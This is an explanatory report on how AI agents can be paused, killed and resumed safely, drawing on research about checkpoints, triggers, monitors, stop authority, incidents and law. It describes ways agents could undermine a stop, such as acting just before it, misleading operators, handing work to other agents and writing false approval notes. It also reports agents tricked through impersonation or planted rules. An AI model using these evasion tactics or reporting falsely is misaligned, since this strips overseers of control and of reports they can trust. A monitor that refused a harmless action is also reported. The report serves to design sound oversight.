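Suppose an agent has to move $500 from account A to account B at a different bank. It has to make one call to debit A and another to credit B, and the operator orders a stop between the two calls. If both accounts were in one database, a transaction could make the two changes succeed or fail together, but separate banks rarely offer that.

After an immediate kill, $500 has left A and has not reached B. If the kill arrived after the bank took the money but before the harness recorded the result, the history contains no debit, and the agent may debit A again when someone resumes it.

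Programmers usually prevent duplicate payments with a reference number, which lets the bank recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence* why this fails with agents. A conventional program resends the request with the same number, but a restored model writes the request again and may invent a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. They ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B against a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint from before the payment, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. The test was small, but the cause does not depend on this model, because a checkpoint does not contain reference numbers created after it was saved. The harness should create the number and save it before the call.

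With a grace period, the agent or its harness can send the credit before the kill. If B's bank is offline for longer than the grace period, the result is the same as with an immediate kill. If the operator ordered the stop because the payment was fraudulent, sending the credit during the grace period completes the fraud.

An outside log handles both problems. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, makes the payment on the agent's behalf.

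1. Before any money moves, the program records the transfer, a reference number for each step, and a compensating step that would refund A.
2. It debits A under the first number and records the bank's answer.
3. The stop arrives, and the operator kills the agent.
4. A recovery program finds a transfer with no final entry. It asks both banks about the reference numbers and learns that the debit went through and the credit did not.
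5. A person or a fixed rule decides whether to complete the payment or refund it. The recovery program sends that one request, under its recorded number, until the bank confirms it.

If A began with $1,000 and B with nothing, the outcomes are as follows.

| Method | A | B | What remains to worry about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate kill | $500 | $0 | Missing money, and a second debit on resuming |
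| Grace period, B's bank working | $500 | $500 | The payment may be the one the operator wanted to stop |
| Grace period, B's bank offline | $500 | $0 | As for an immediate kill |
| Outside log, payment completed | $500 | $500 | Nothing, if the payment was legitimate |
| Outside log, payment refunded | $1,000 | $0 | Both entries stay on A's statement |

Compensation is a new action that offsets an old one, so some effects of the old action can remain, such as an overdraft fee. Some actions have no good compensation. For example, a second email can correct the first but can't unsend it. The recovery program needs its own credentials because a thorough stop revokes the agent's.

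Few agents have such a log. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call will take effect only once. They propose a log in which a second model judges whether a new request repeats an old one, but they have not built it, and the second model could misjudge. Li and colleagues rank transactions and rollback among their highest-priority open problems, and recommend logging each step before it runs.

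### What a pause can save

| Part of the agent's situation | Can a pause save it? |
|---|---|
| Conversation history | Yes, as text that the model reads again |
| Cached computation | Yes, or the server can recompute it from the text |
| The model's hidden reasoning | Only if its provider keeps it |
| Files | Yes |
| Running programs | Yes, if the snapshot includes their memory |
| Open connections | Only until the other side closes them |
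| Promises to other people | The wording, but the deadline still passes |
| The outside world | No |

Existing systems save different parts of this list. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them and found three groups. Some save the framework's own records, such as the conversation and the list of completed tasks. Others save the project's files, which is common among coding agents. The most complete systems save a whole sandbox, including the memory of running programs.

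A partial save can be worse than none if the restored parts no longer fit together. Suppose an agent repairs a file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If someone then restores the old file but keeps the new history, the agent may release the faulty version as tested. Wu and colleagues identify five causes of such errors:

- the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs;
- it combines parts saved at different moments;
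- the outside world has changed, for example because someone on a saved list of recipients has left the company;
- a repeated step turns out differently, as when a random selection of tests misses a fault that the first selection caught;
- the restored history omits an action whose effects remain, as in the double payment.

They replayed 347 recorded benchmark tasks on five systems and found such failures across the different designs. None of the systems they reviewed had a general way to recheck outside conditions before continuing.

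Saving files and memory together avoids some of these errors. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), a file-system snapshot takes 10 to 100 milliseconds but omits running programs, while a snapshot of a small virtual machine takes between 200 milliseconds and 2 seconds. *DeltaBox* is designed to save both files and memory within milliseconds. The difference in speed hardly matters in an emergency, because the operator can freeze the agent before taking the snapshot.

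*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends checkpoints to remote services. The system takes a snapshot of local files and programs between tool calls and records how to reverse each remote change. For a database, it saves the original values in the same transaction that overwrites them. After a rollback, it adds a description of the restored state to the agent's history, so that the model does not rely on changes that no longer exist. The system added 1 to 3 percent to the running time of system and database administration tasks. It can reverse remote changes only when the requests pass through it and the service offers a way to undo them.

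A stricter approach is to save an agent only when little can go wrong. *TenonAgent* (2026) removes a sandbox from memory only between actions, after every process has ended and the harness has recorded the outcome. Later actions also must not depend on an open connection or a background program, so if the agent has started a server that later steps need, the sandbox stays in memory. An operator could use the same conditions to decide when a routine pause is safe, but can't wait for them in an emergency.

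### Resuming

Li and colleagues found that none of five widely used agents documents a way to suspend a live run. The agents' checkpoints rewind the code and the conversation. Resuming a session restores its text but not the state of the programs that were running.

The three coding agents described earlier accepted forged records on resuming because none of them checks where a saved record came from. Only the format mattered, and a record in the wrong format had no effect in any of six runs. Anyone who can edit the saved session, including the agent itself, can therefore influence what happens after the stop. To prevent this, the operator can store the record where the agent can't write, compute a digital fingerprint of it at the moment of the stop, and check that the fingerprint still matches before resuming.

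Permissions need a similar check. In the same tests, a resumed session did not inherit its earlier permission mode, which is the safer behaviour. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that rechecks permissions whenever a new copy of an agent starts from a checkpoint. It drops any that have expired or been revoked, so an old checkpoint can't restore them.

How an agent stops can affect whether it repeats finished work when it resumes. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five agent frameworks with fixed scripts in place of models. LangGraph did not repeat completed work after a planned pause, but it did after SIGKILL. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. Khan also had several processes resume the same LangGraph pause at once, though one approval should have allowed only one action. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action. Khan's remedy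 is to mark the approval as used in shared storage before any process continues.

A pause also needs a rule for how it ends. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a pause saves the agent's state and lasts until a stated condition becomes true or an optional time limit runs out. The agent resumes in either case. This is reasonable for an agent waiting on a routine check, but when a safety stop reaches its time limit, the system should kill the agent or extend the pause. Otherwise, the agent will resume if nobody responds in time.

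Even an intact history may be out of date. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes an agent that read a shop's settings when orders of 100 or more qualified for free shipping. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50, but the agent still answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. Li and colleagues had better results when another program changed a file during a task. The model preserved the change in all 99 valid runs, either by rereading the file or by adding to its end. A model may therefore detect changes by itself, but the harness can make this more reliable by listing everything that changed during the pause and requiring the agent to reread it before acting.

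### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Many models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The serving software can stop the reasoning at any token, but a user may still want a useful answer, or may want to correct the task without starting again. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of interruption on mathematics and programming problems in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* They recorded how long each model reasoned on a problem, then interrupted it at points between 10 and 90 percent of that length.

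A hard interruption closed the reasoning section and made the model answer. Later interruptions generally gave better answers. After early interruptions on difficult problems, some answers were up to ten times their usual length because the models kept reasoning inside the answer or, in programming tasks, in code comments. Closing the reasoning section is therefore an in-band stop, and an operator who needs a firm limit also has to cap the number of tokens in the answer.

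In a soft interruption, the researchers asked the model to work faster. Two of the three main models generally complied, but on difficult problems they sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, a failure the researchers call panic. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percent.

An update-driven interruption changes the problem partway through, for instance by correcting the range of a variable. Accuracy fell by up to 60 percent when the update came late. In most of the errors, the model treated the correction as doubtful and kept working on the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified the update, removed this difficulty on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and helped less on harder ones. The sentence is not evidence that the update is correct and would presumably make a false update more convincing too, so only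 the harness should be able to insert it.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that most models recovered from mistakes inserted into their reasoning. The two strongest stayed above 99 percent accuracy after as many as five wrong continuations. Models probably recover better from these mistakes than from updates because the question hasn't changed, so they can return to it and work out the answer again, whereas after an update the original question is itself wrong.

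Both experiments used models without tools. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents with a new message during 165 tasks on websites, by default 60 percent of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 percent of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest of the six models completed about 23 percent. Developers have since released stronger models. The comparison runs never received the message, so the figures do not show how the agents would have done with the full request from the start, or how much the interruption itself lowered their completion rate.

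Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. An operator who pauses an agent to correct it can therefore require approval for its first ten or so actions after the correction. If those actions still follow the old request, the operator can start a new session with the corrected one. Starting again takes more computation, but the new session doesn't include the outdated reasoning.

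## Deciding what triggers the stop and who may order it

After a timer interrupt, the kernel usually resumes the interrupted process within a fraction of a second. A halt channel needs a different rule because it is meant to keep an agent stopped when the agent shouldn't continue. Its builder has to decide what triggers the stop and who may order it.

### Four triggers

Suppose the programmer again leaves an agent to keep a website's tests passing overnight. A timer with a fixed interval would stop the agent after, say, two hours and keep it stopped until someone approved another two.

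A budget stops the agent after it has taken a set number of actions or spent a set amount of money. Li and colleagues found no limit on tokens, memory, files or network traffic in the agents they examined. Because tokens cost money and detecting heavy spending doesn't stop it, they recommend a token budget that halts a task before it drains the account. Before each call, the harness should reserve the most that call could cost. If it adds up the cost only afterwards, the last call can exceed the limit.

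A heartbeat is a signal that one machine sends another at regular intervals, and its absence triggers the stop. Leases work on the same principle. In Guillotine, the hypervisor cores and the administrators' console send each other heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. The signal must go both ways because a failed console could not order a stop. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests sending a similar signal to every data-centre chip, which would stop working if no message arrived within a minute. This would act far sooner than Petrie's licences, which could last for days, but a brief network failure would be more likely to trigger a stop.

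Of these triggers, only an alarm, raised by a detector or a person, depends on whether the agent seems to be doing harm.

| Trigger | What stops the agent | Judgement needed for the stop | Harm possible before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | Time runs out | None | Whatever the agent can do in the interval |
| Budget | A count or sum reaches its limit | None | The limit times the worst single action |
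| Lost heartbeat | A signal stops arriving | None | No limit while the signal continues |
| Alarm | A detector or person reports a problem | Needed every time | No limit if nobody notices |

A limit on the number of actions can cap losses if each action can do only a little damage. An agent that may make 20 payments of at most $100 can spend no more than $2,000 before someone reviews its work. The same limit gives little protection against an agent with shell access, because one command can delete a mailbox.

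The fixed interval and the budget postpone judgement until the review. If the reviewer approves every request without looking, the agent keeps running with only short breaks. A heartbeat has a similar weakness, because a controller that sends the signal automatically will keep a harmful agent running. An operator therefore needs an alarm as well, and the other triggers limit the damage when the alarm fails.

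### Why no detector can be perfect

A fixed limit works on any program because it needs only a clock or a counter. A harm trigger has to distinguish harmful from harmless behaviour, and *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proves that no program can do this correctly in every case. The argument builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can always determine whether another program will finish.

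1. Suppose a program called Harm always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then carries out a harmful act.
3. The new program harms people if T finishes, and otherwise never reaches the harmful act.
4. Harm's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T finishes.
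5. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, is impossible in principle. They define containment as blocking the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise. A control that never lets the machine start would prevent all harm but not meet this definition, because it would also block harmless work. Their theorem therefore rules out a perfect detector of harm, but not a switch that works whenever someone uses it.

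The proof also applies only to checking arbitrary programs, as *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) points out. Engineers can choose to run only the kinds of programs they know how to check. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and argue that such checks suit narrow uses such as train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would run general programs and take the state of the world as its input.

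*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems that always halt. Each pass through a neural network finishes, but an agent that keeps calling the network may never finish. A counter outside the loop can stop the agent after N steps. Step 4 of the proof then fails, because running T for N steps shows whether it finishes within N steps.

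A system that is certain to halt could in principle be tested on every possible input, but there are far too many inputs to finish. An input of L bits has 2^L possible values, which is about 10^301 for 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a short sentence. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any rejected output with a harmless one. This needs far less computation, but someone still has to define harm precisely enough for a program to check, and they consider this the main difficulty.

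*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that checking finite systems one at a time does not give a method for all of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem rules out such a general method. If a system can rewrite itself, a certificate for the current version may not cover later ones. This is a serious problem for certifying an agent in advance, but a time limit needs no certificate. It also applies to rewritten versions, provided that no version can alter the clock.

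Limiting an agent's running time therefore guarantees that it will stop, but doesn't show whether it will do harm first. Harm often depends on facts outside the computer. The same delete command may remove rubbish or the only copy of someone's research, and counting the program's steps doesn't reveal which.

### How many alarms are real

A detector can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful. The detector catches 99 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Out of a million runs, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

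| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 1 in 100. If a person spends ten minutes on each alarm, finding one harmful run takes about 17 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Catching the remaining 1 percent of harmful runs would hardly change the share of alarms that are real.

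The problem gets worse if the detector checks every action. If each check of a harmless action has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a harmless run of 100 actions has a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^100).

A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the alarms to about 98 real ones and 100 false ones, if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. But two detectors built on the same model may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little. The first response to an alarm should also be easy to reverse, because an operator can tolerate pausing 100 harmless agents for a few minutes, but not killing them and losing their work.

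Some agents already have a second model that approves or refuses their actions. When Li and colleagues tested two such monitors with harmless actions, one approved all 30 and the other approved 14 of 15. The second monitor refused an action on a harmless test file, describing it as "irreversible local destruction". One error in 45 is too few to estimate a rate, but the calculation shows that even a rate of 1 or 2 percent would matter.

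In the same experiment, the researchers tested monitor failure by giving each agent five kinds of faulty reply from its monitor, including an empty reply, a dropped connection and 100 seconds of silence. Both agents blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. Engineers call this failing closed, and it is the right default for a check that runs before an action. A monitor that runs alongside the agent also needs a heartbeat, because otherwise a monitor that has failed looks the same as one that has found no problem.

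Both monitors read text the agent wrote, and one also read the agent's justification for the action. A harmful agent could use that text to argue for approval, although the researchers did not test whether this works. After the only refusal, the monitor sent the agent a message that it could try another tool. That may help an honest agent finish its task, but an alarm meant to stop an agent should go to the harness and the operator.

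Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. An agent can take several steps while a person reads the alert, so the system should pause the agent first and then ask the person.

A detector must also cover everything the agent does. In October 2026, outside testers reported that some agent activity at one AI developer had gone unmonitored, so that activity could not have triggered an alarm.

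### Keeping the clock out of the agent's reach

Fixed intervals, heartbeats and expiring permissions all depend on a clock. The coding agents described earlier had no reason to suspect the false time they accepted from a tool. When the same tool gave the true time, they reached the correct date in all 15 control runs. An agent with a shell can compare a suspicious date with the system clock, but one without a shell may have nothing to check it against.

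Li and colleagues identify three kinds of decision that a false time could affect. An agent might accept an expired credential, act before a waiting period has ended, or record events in the wrong order. Suppose a company forbids changes to its website until Monday. If a tool reports on Saturday that it is Monday, an agent that enforces the rule for itself may publish its changes two days early.

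The harness should therefore make such decisions itself, using a clock that neither the model nor its tools can set. If the harness compares times of day on the ordinary system clock, an agent with administrator rights could set that clock back an hour and run for an extra hour. The harness can measure intervals with a monotonic clock, which counts elapsed time and never goes backwards, but for calendar dates it needs a time server whose replies it can authenticate. A clock on another computer also protects the limit from an agent that takes over the machine it runs on.

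Budgets need the same protection. If the harness keeps the running total in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can reset it. The model provider can count tokens and the bank can count payments, and the agent can't edit either count.

### Who may order a stop

A stop order may come too late if only a few people can give it, but letting anyone give it would allow a stranger to shut the agent down. Mickens and colleagues deal with this in Guillotine by requiring fewer votes to tighten isolation than to loosen it. Three of the system's seven administrators can move it to a stricter isolation level, but five must agree to move it to a looser one.

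A hostile model would therefore have to persuade or deceive five administrators to win more freedom. It would also have to sway five to block stricter isolation, since any three of the others could still impose it. But three dishonest administrators could shut the system down and keep it down, because only four would remain to vote for reopening. That may be acceptable for a dangerous experimental model, but not for an agent that helps run a hospital.

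Even three votes may be hard to collect at night. If each of the seven administrators has an independent 50 percent chance of being reachable, the chance of reaching at least three is 77 percent, and the chance of reaching at least five is 23 percent. Guillotine can tighten isolation without a vote when its detector raises an alarm or a heartbeat fails. For an ordinary agent, one person on call should be able to order a pause, but resuming should require a second person's approval.

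The system must also check who is giving the order. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) tested agents that took instructions on Discord, a chat service. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the researcher's account number hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. There, the agent accepted the name and obeyed orders to shut down, delete its memory and settings files, and transfer administrator access.

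In the same study, a researcher who was not an agent's owner got it to agree to stop without impersonating anyone. The agent had published researchers' names without permission, and the researcher, one of those named, demanded bigger and bigger amends until it agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute itself. When its owner told it to stay, it agreed at once.

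In another test, a researcher persuaded an agent to save a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added to the rules a "security test day" on which the agent was to get other agents to shut down, and the agent tried. An agent that can send stop orders to others therefore needs the same checks as a person who can send them.

Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, but the model would still be the one doing the checking. A program outside the model can check a stop order more reliably:

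1. The order names the agent, the action (pause, kill or resume), a serial number and an expiry time.
2. The person giving the order signs it with a digital key that the agent cannot read.
3. The program checks the signature, the expiry time, whether this person may order this action, and whether the serial number is new.
4. If everything is correct, the program carries out the order and records it where the agent cannot alter the record.

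The serial number prevents someone from copying an old resume order and sending it again after a later stop. The checks can be looser for a pause than for a kill or a resume, because a false pause usually does little harm. A physical pause button in a locked room may need no signature, which is useful if the login service fails.

### When nobody presses the button

People may not use a stop even when they have one. Perez describes an accident at a Boston-area station in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The danger was visible, and anyone could have pressed the button without permission or expertise.

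An agent's operator has more reasons to hesitate. The evidence is usually less clear, and a stop may interrupt valuable work. People who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much and to lose focus when they seldom have to act. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that even when a kill switch is trivial to build, companies have incentives not to use it, because a shutdown hurts their operations and competitive position. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test run could continue, weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

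Companies can make the decision easier by writing down beforehand which signs require a pause and who must order it. They can also promise not to punish someone who pauses an agent in good faith and turns out to be wrong. For the most dangerous agents, a safer default is to stop at fixed intervals unless someone approves more time. The agent then stops even if its operator is asleep, distracted or afraid to act.

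### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez, a legal scholar, argues that a stop is an institution as well as a device, and analyses it in four dimensions:

- technical affordances, meaning what people can physically or technically stop;
- interruption authority, meaning who may stop it;
- epistemic triggers, meaning what evidence justifies a stop;
- epistemic standing, meaning whose knowledge counts in the decision.

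An episode in June 2026 involved all four. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, citing a way to get around their safeguards. Anthropic could cut off access but couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government used export-control powers because no law specifically covered stopping AI systems. Anthropic disputed the evidence, arguing that the method was narrow and already known, and the two sides disagreed about whose assessment should prevail. Anthropic restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter that blocked the method.

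To find out how often anyone stops a harmful system, Perez studied 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of them, or 80 percent, nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. The interruptions in the other 241 came from the following sources.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
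| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Perez judged that a stop had been available but unused in 340 of the 972 incidents without one. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. In 506 of these, the gap was legal or institutional, meaning the technology existed but nobody had clear authority to use or require it. In the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

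The pattern was different for systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, including self-driving cars and robots as well as software agents. The missing element was technical in 30 of 35 such cases. The sample is small, but it suggests that people who build agents can't leave the problem to lawmakers. Stops were also more common for these systems, occurring in 32 percent of incidents, compared with 18 percent for systems that did not act as agents.

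The 80 percent figure does not measure how often stop mechanisms fail, because the database collects reported harms and near misses, and a stop that quietly prevents an accident rarely appears in it. A product withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop, so a one-second car crash was usually recorded as "no stop".

The classification is uncertain too. Two AI models from rival companies coded every incident independently. They agreed in about 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled the disagreements by rules fixed in advance, then rechecked 24 harder cases in which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The models' ratings of how autonomously a system acted were among the least reliable. The large share of legal gaps depends partly on a decision to count deepfakes and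 similar content as a legal problem.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, cover an AI system in operation. The other four mainly cover a service or its use. Vietnam's law divides the duties most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require them to do so. None of the forty documents fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume. The list is not exhaustive and includes voluntary documents, so it can't be used to estimate the share of the world's AI laws that require a stop.

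Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26(5), an organisation using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed. The Act doesn't specify what evidence justifies pressing the button, and no public authority has the power to press it. Authorities can order a system's withdrawal or recall, which may include disabling it.

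The Act became law in 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a provider needs to check which date now applies to its system.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After an incident of a kind defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures, and the developer would have to preserve the model and its operating records. The bill does not specify a sequence for the measures or cover the servers, chips and power supply that the model runs on.

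The bill was with a House subcommittee in early October, and Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed it as a proposal in mid-November, along with a Senate bill and another House bill. Any of the three that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all its derivatives, and to state in advance when they would do so. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. An executive order directs state agencies, so a general duty on private developers to build a switch would normally still need a statute.

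## What changes when the agent can foresee its own interruption

A program that sorts a list executes the same instructions in the same order whether the timer fires every millisecond or never. Engineers rely on this when they decide how long a program may run between interrupts, how to measure its processor use and what to save when they pause it. Even if a program's behavior did depend on the timer, the timer would still guarantee when kernel code runs. But it wouldn't guarantee what the program does before then, which an operator also cares about.

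An agent may behave differently if it has information that it will be stopped. Its instructions may include a time limit, it may read in an email that a newer model will replace it, and its training data probably included stories about machines that resist being switched off. An agent foresees a stop, in the sense used here, if information about the coming stop changes what it does. This requires neither awareness nor a wish to survive. Perez compares the stops on escalators, chemical plants, railways and AI agents, and treats agents as the only case in which the system itself may act strategically against the stop.

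### Programs that time themselves around the interrupt

Some conventional programs already break the assumption. Most operating systems have used the timer interrupt for bookkeeping as well as for taking back the processor. At each tick, the kernel attributed the whole interval since the last tick to whichever process was running. This is usually fair on average, because a process that runs a quarter of the time will be running at about a quarter of the ticks.

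In *Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges* (2007), Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson described a program that kept its processor use from being recorded by sleeping through every tick. They ran it on Linux, with a tick every 4 milliseconds, beside an ordinary program that used as much processor time as it could get. The tick-aware program ran for the first 3.2 milliseconds after each tick, then slept until the next one had passed.

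A fair scheduler would have given each program half the processor. The tick-aware program got 80 percent, while the standard monitoring tool showed it using none. The other program got 20 percent, but the tool showed it using 99.3 percent, so an administrator investigating the heavy use would have suspected the wrong program. The false records also helped the tick-aware program get the processor, because the kernel gave priority to processes that seemed to have used little of it. The tick-aware program needed no administrator rights. Of the seven combinations of operating system and scheduler that the researchers examined, only Mac OS X was immune, because it set its timer for specific events and had no regular tick to anticipate.

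Every timer interrupt in this experiment arrived on time, so the kernel regained the processor 250 times a second, and all five conditions of the guarantee held. Even so, processor time was not divided fairly, and the operator's record of what used it was inaccurate.

Tsafrir and colleagues first changed the kernel to measure each process's running time exactly, at every switch between processes. The tick-aware program still got 80 percent of the processor time. That version of Linux favoured processes that slept often, on the assumption that they were interactive programs such as text editors, and the tick-aware program also slept often. When the researchers removed this preference too, the two programs each got almost exactly half.

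The researchers warn that any periodic safeguard may be vulnerable if someone can anticipate it, and mention army patrol robots that stop at intervals to scan for intruders. An operator who inspects an agent at the start of every hour has the same problem. If the agent can predict the inspections, a harmful job that takes 10 minutes can fit between two of them and escape every time. If the inspections come at random, once an hour on average, the chance that at least one falls within the job is

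1 − e^(−10/60) ≈ 15 percent.

A complete log of the agent's actions, kept where the agent can't alter it, would record the job every time. Tsafrir and colleagues likewise preferred exact accounting to a randomised clock, which adds overhead and needs random numbers that an attacker can't predict.

Some processors deliberately tell a program about its interruptions. Intel's SGX feature can protect part of a program, known as an enclave, from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. But a hostile operating system can set the timer precisely enough to interrupt the enclave after every instruction, and can work out secrets such as encryption keys by counting the interruptions. *AEX-Notify* (Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that Intel has added to the SGX specification. After each interruption, the processor runs a handler inside the enclave.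 The handler fetches the memory that the next instruction needs, so that the instruction finishes too quickly for the timer to interrupt it reliably.

Without the defence, an attacker could step through an enclave one instruction at a time with no errors. With it, an attempt to stop after exactly one instruction succeeded about 4 percent of the time, and at most 22 percent when the attacker also slowed the enclave by competing for its cache. An attack usually needs many such steps in a row, so the probabilities multiply. At 22 percent per step, ten steps in a row would succeed about three times in ten million. However, *AEX-NStep* (2025) describes a later attack that obtained a key from an enclave even with the defence switched on.

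The enclave can't refuse an interrupt, and the kernel can stop it permanently by never resuming it. The notification prevents only a use of the interrupt that depended on the enclave not knowing it had been interrupted. With an agent, the operator is the legitimate party and the interrupted software is the one under suspicion, so a notice has drawbacks as well as benefits. It can prompt a cooperative agent to recheck its files after a pause, but an uncooperative agent can also learn from it that someone is watching.

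### What a model can know about a pause

A language model can't detect a pause between two tokens. It computes the probabilities of the next token, P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), from the text so far, and the time is not an input. If the serving software stops after token n and resumes a week later with the same text, the model computes the same probabilities as it would have after 20 milliseconds. The tick-aware program also needed outside information, which it got from a processor counter that any program could read.

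An agent learns of a pause from the text that reaches the model. The evidence may be a timestamp, a date returned by a tool, an expired login, a file someone else has changed, or a notice from the harness. An operator can leave out the notice and many timestamps, but can't hide every change in the outside world.

An agent can learn about a future stop from what it reads. The system prompt may state a limit of 200 steps, a shared calendar may list a shutdown, or the agent's own history may show that a person reviews its work every two hours. An operator who wants a stop to be a surprise has to keep such details out of everything the agent can read. Even then, the agent may act on the general possibility of a stop, which it could know about from its training data.

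### Four ways around an intact interrupt

Suppose the agent that keeps a website's tests passing overnight reads in a shared calendar that its operator will shut it down at 6 a.m. The agent can't set the clock, block the stop order or alter the software that will carry it out, and the hardware works. The agent could still do four things that make the stop less useful.

The agent could act before the stop, for example by publishing an untested version of the website at 5:55. All five conditions of the guarantee would still hold, and the stop would arrive on time. When an agent doesn't anticipate its stops, its average rate of harm is a reasonable guide to what it will do in the time left. But an agent that does anticipate them could use that time to do whatever is hardest to undo, so the operator should set the interval according to the worst action available. Irreversible actions should need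 approval at any hour.

An agent that foresees its interruption could influence the person or rule that decides whether to stop it. It might persuade the operator to postpone the shutdown until noon by making the work look nearly finished in a report, or it could avoid triggering an alarm by keeping its activity just below the threshold. The agent still cannot reach the clock, the order or the stopping software. The remaining condition, that the kernel acts once it has control, is met only in form, because the controller regains control and then returns it to the agent. The Linux scheduler did the same when it kept choosing the tick-aware program because of records that the program had distorted. The operator can keep the decision independent by basing it on evidence that the agent did not write, such as the bank's record of payments.

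An agent that expects to be stopped at 6:00 could arrange for its work to continue elsewhere, perhaps by asking another agent to take over at 6:01. The guarantee covers only one processor, and every condition still holds there, but the operator can no longer infer that the activity has stopped because the process has. Ordinary programs leave processes running by accident, but an agent could do it because it expects to be stopped. The operator's best protection is to limit what the agent can start before it learns of the stop.

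Finally, the agent could shape what someone later resumes. If it falsely writes in its notes that the operator has approved the new version, it will read this as fact in the next session. The conditions hold throughout, and the harness saves the notes exactly as they are. A digital fingerprint taken at the moment of the stop can reveal later tampering but can't show whether the record was true when the agent wrote it. After a stop for suspected misconduct, the operator should resume from a checkpoint made before the suspicious behaviour began, or start a new session with instructions written by a person.

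None of this has to be malicious. A conscientious employee who hears that the office will close at six may hurry, ask for more time, hand work to a colleague and leave notes for the morning. An operator who shut down every agent that did such things would stop many useful ones, so it is more practical to limit what these actions can achieve.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

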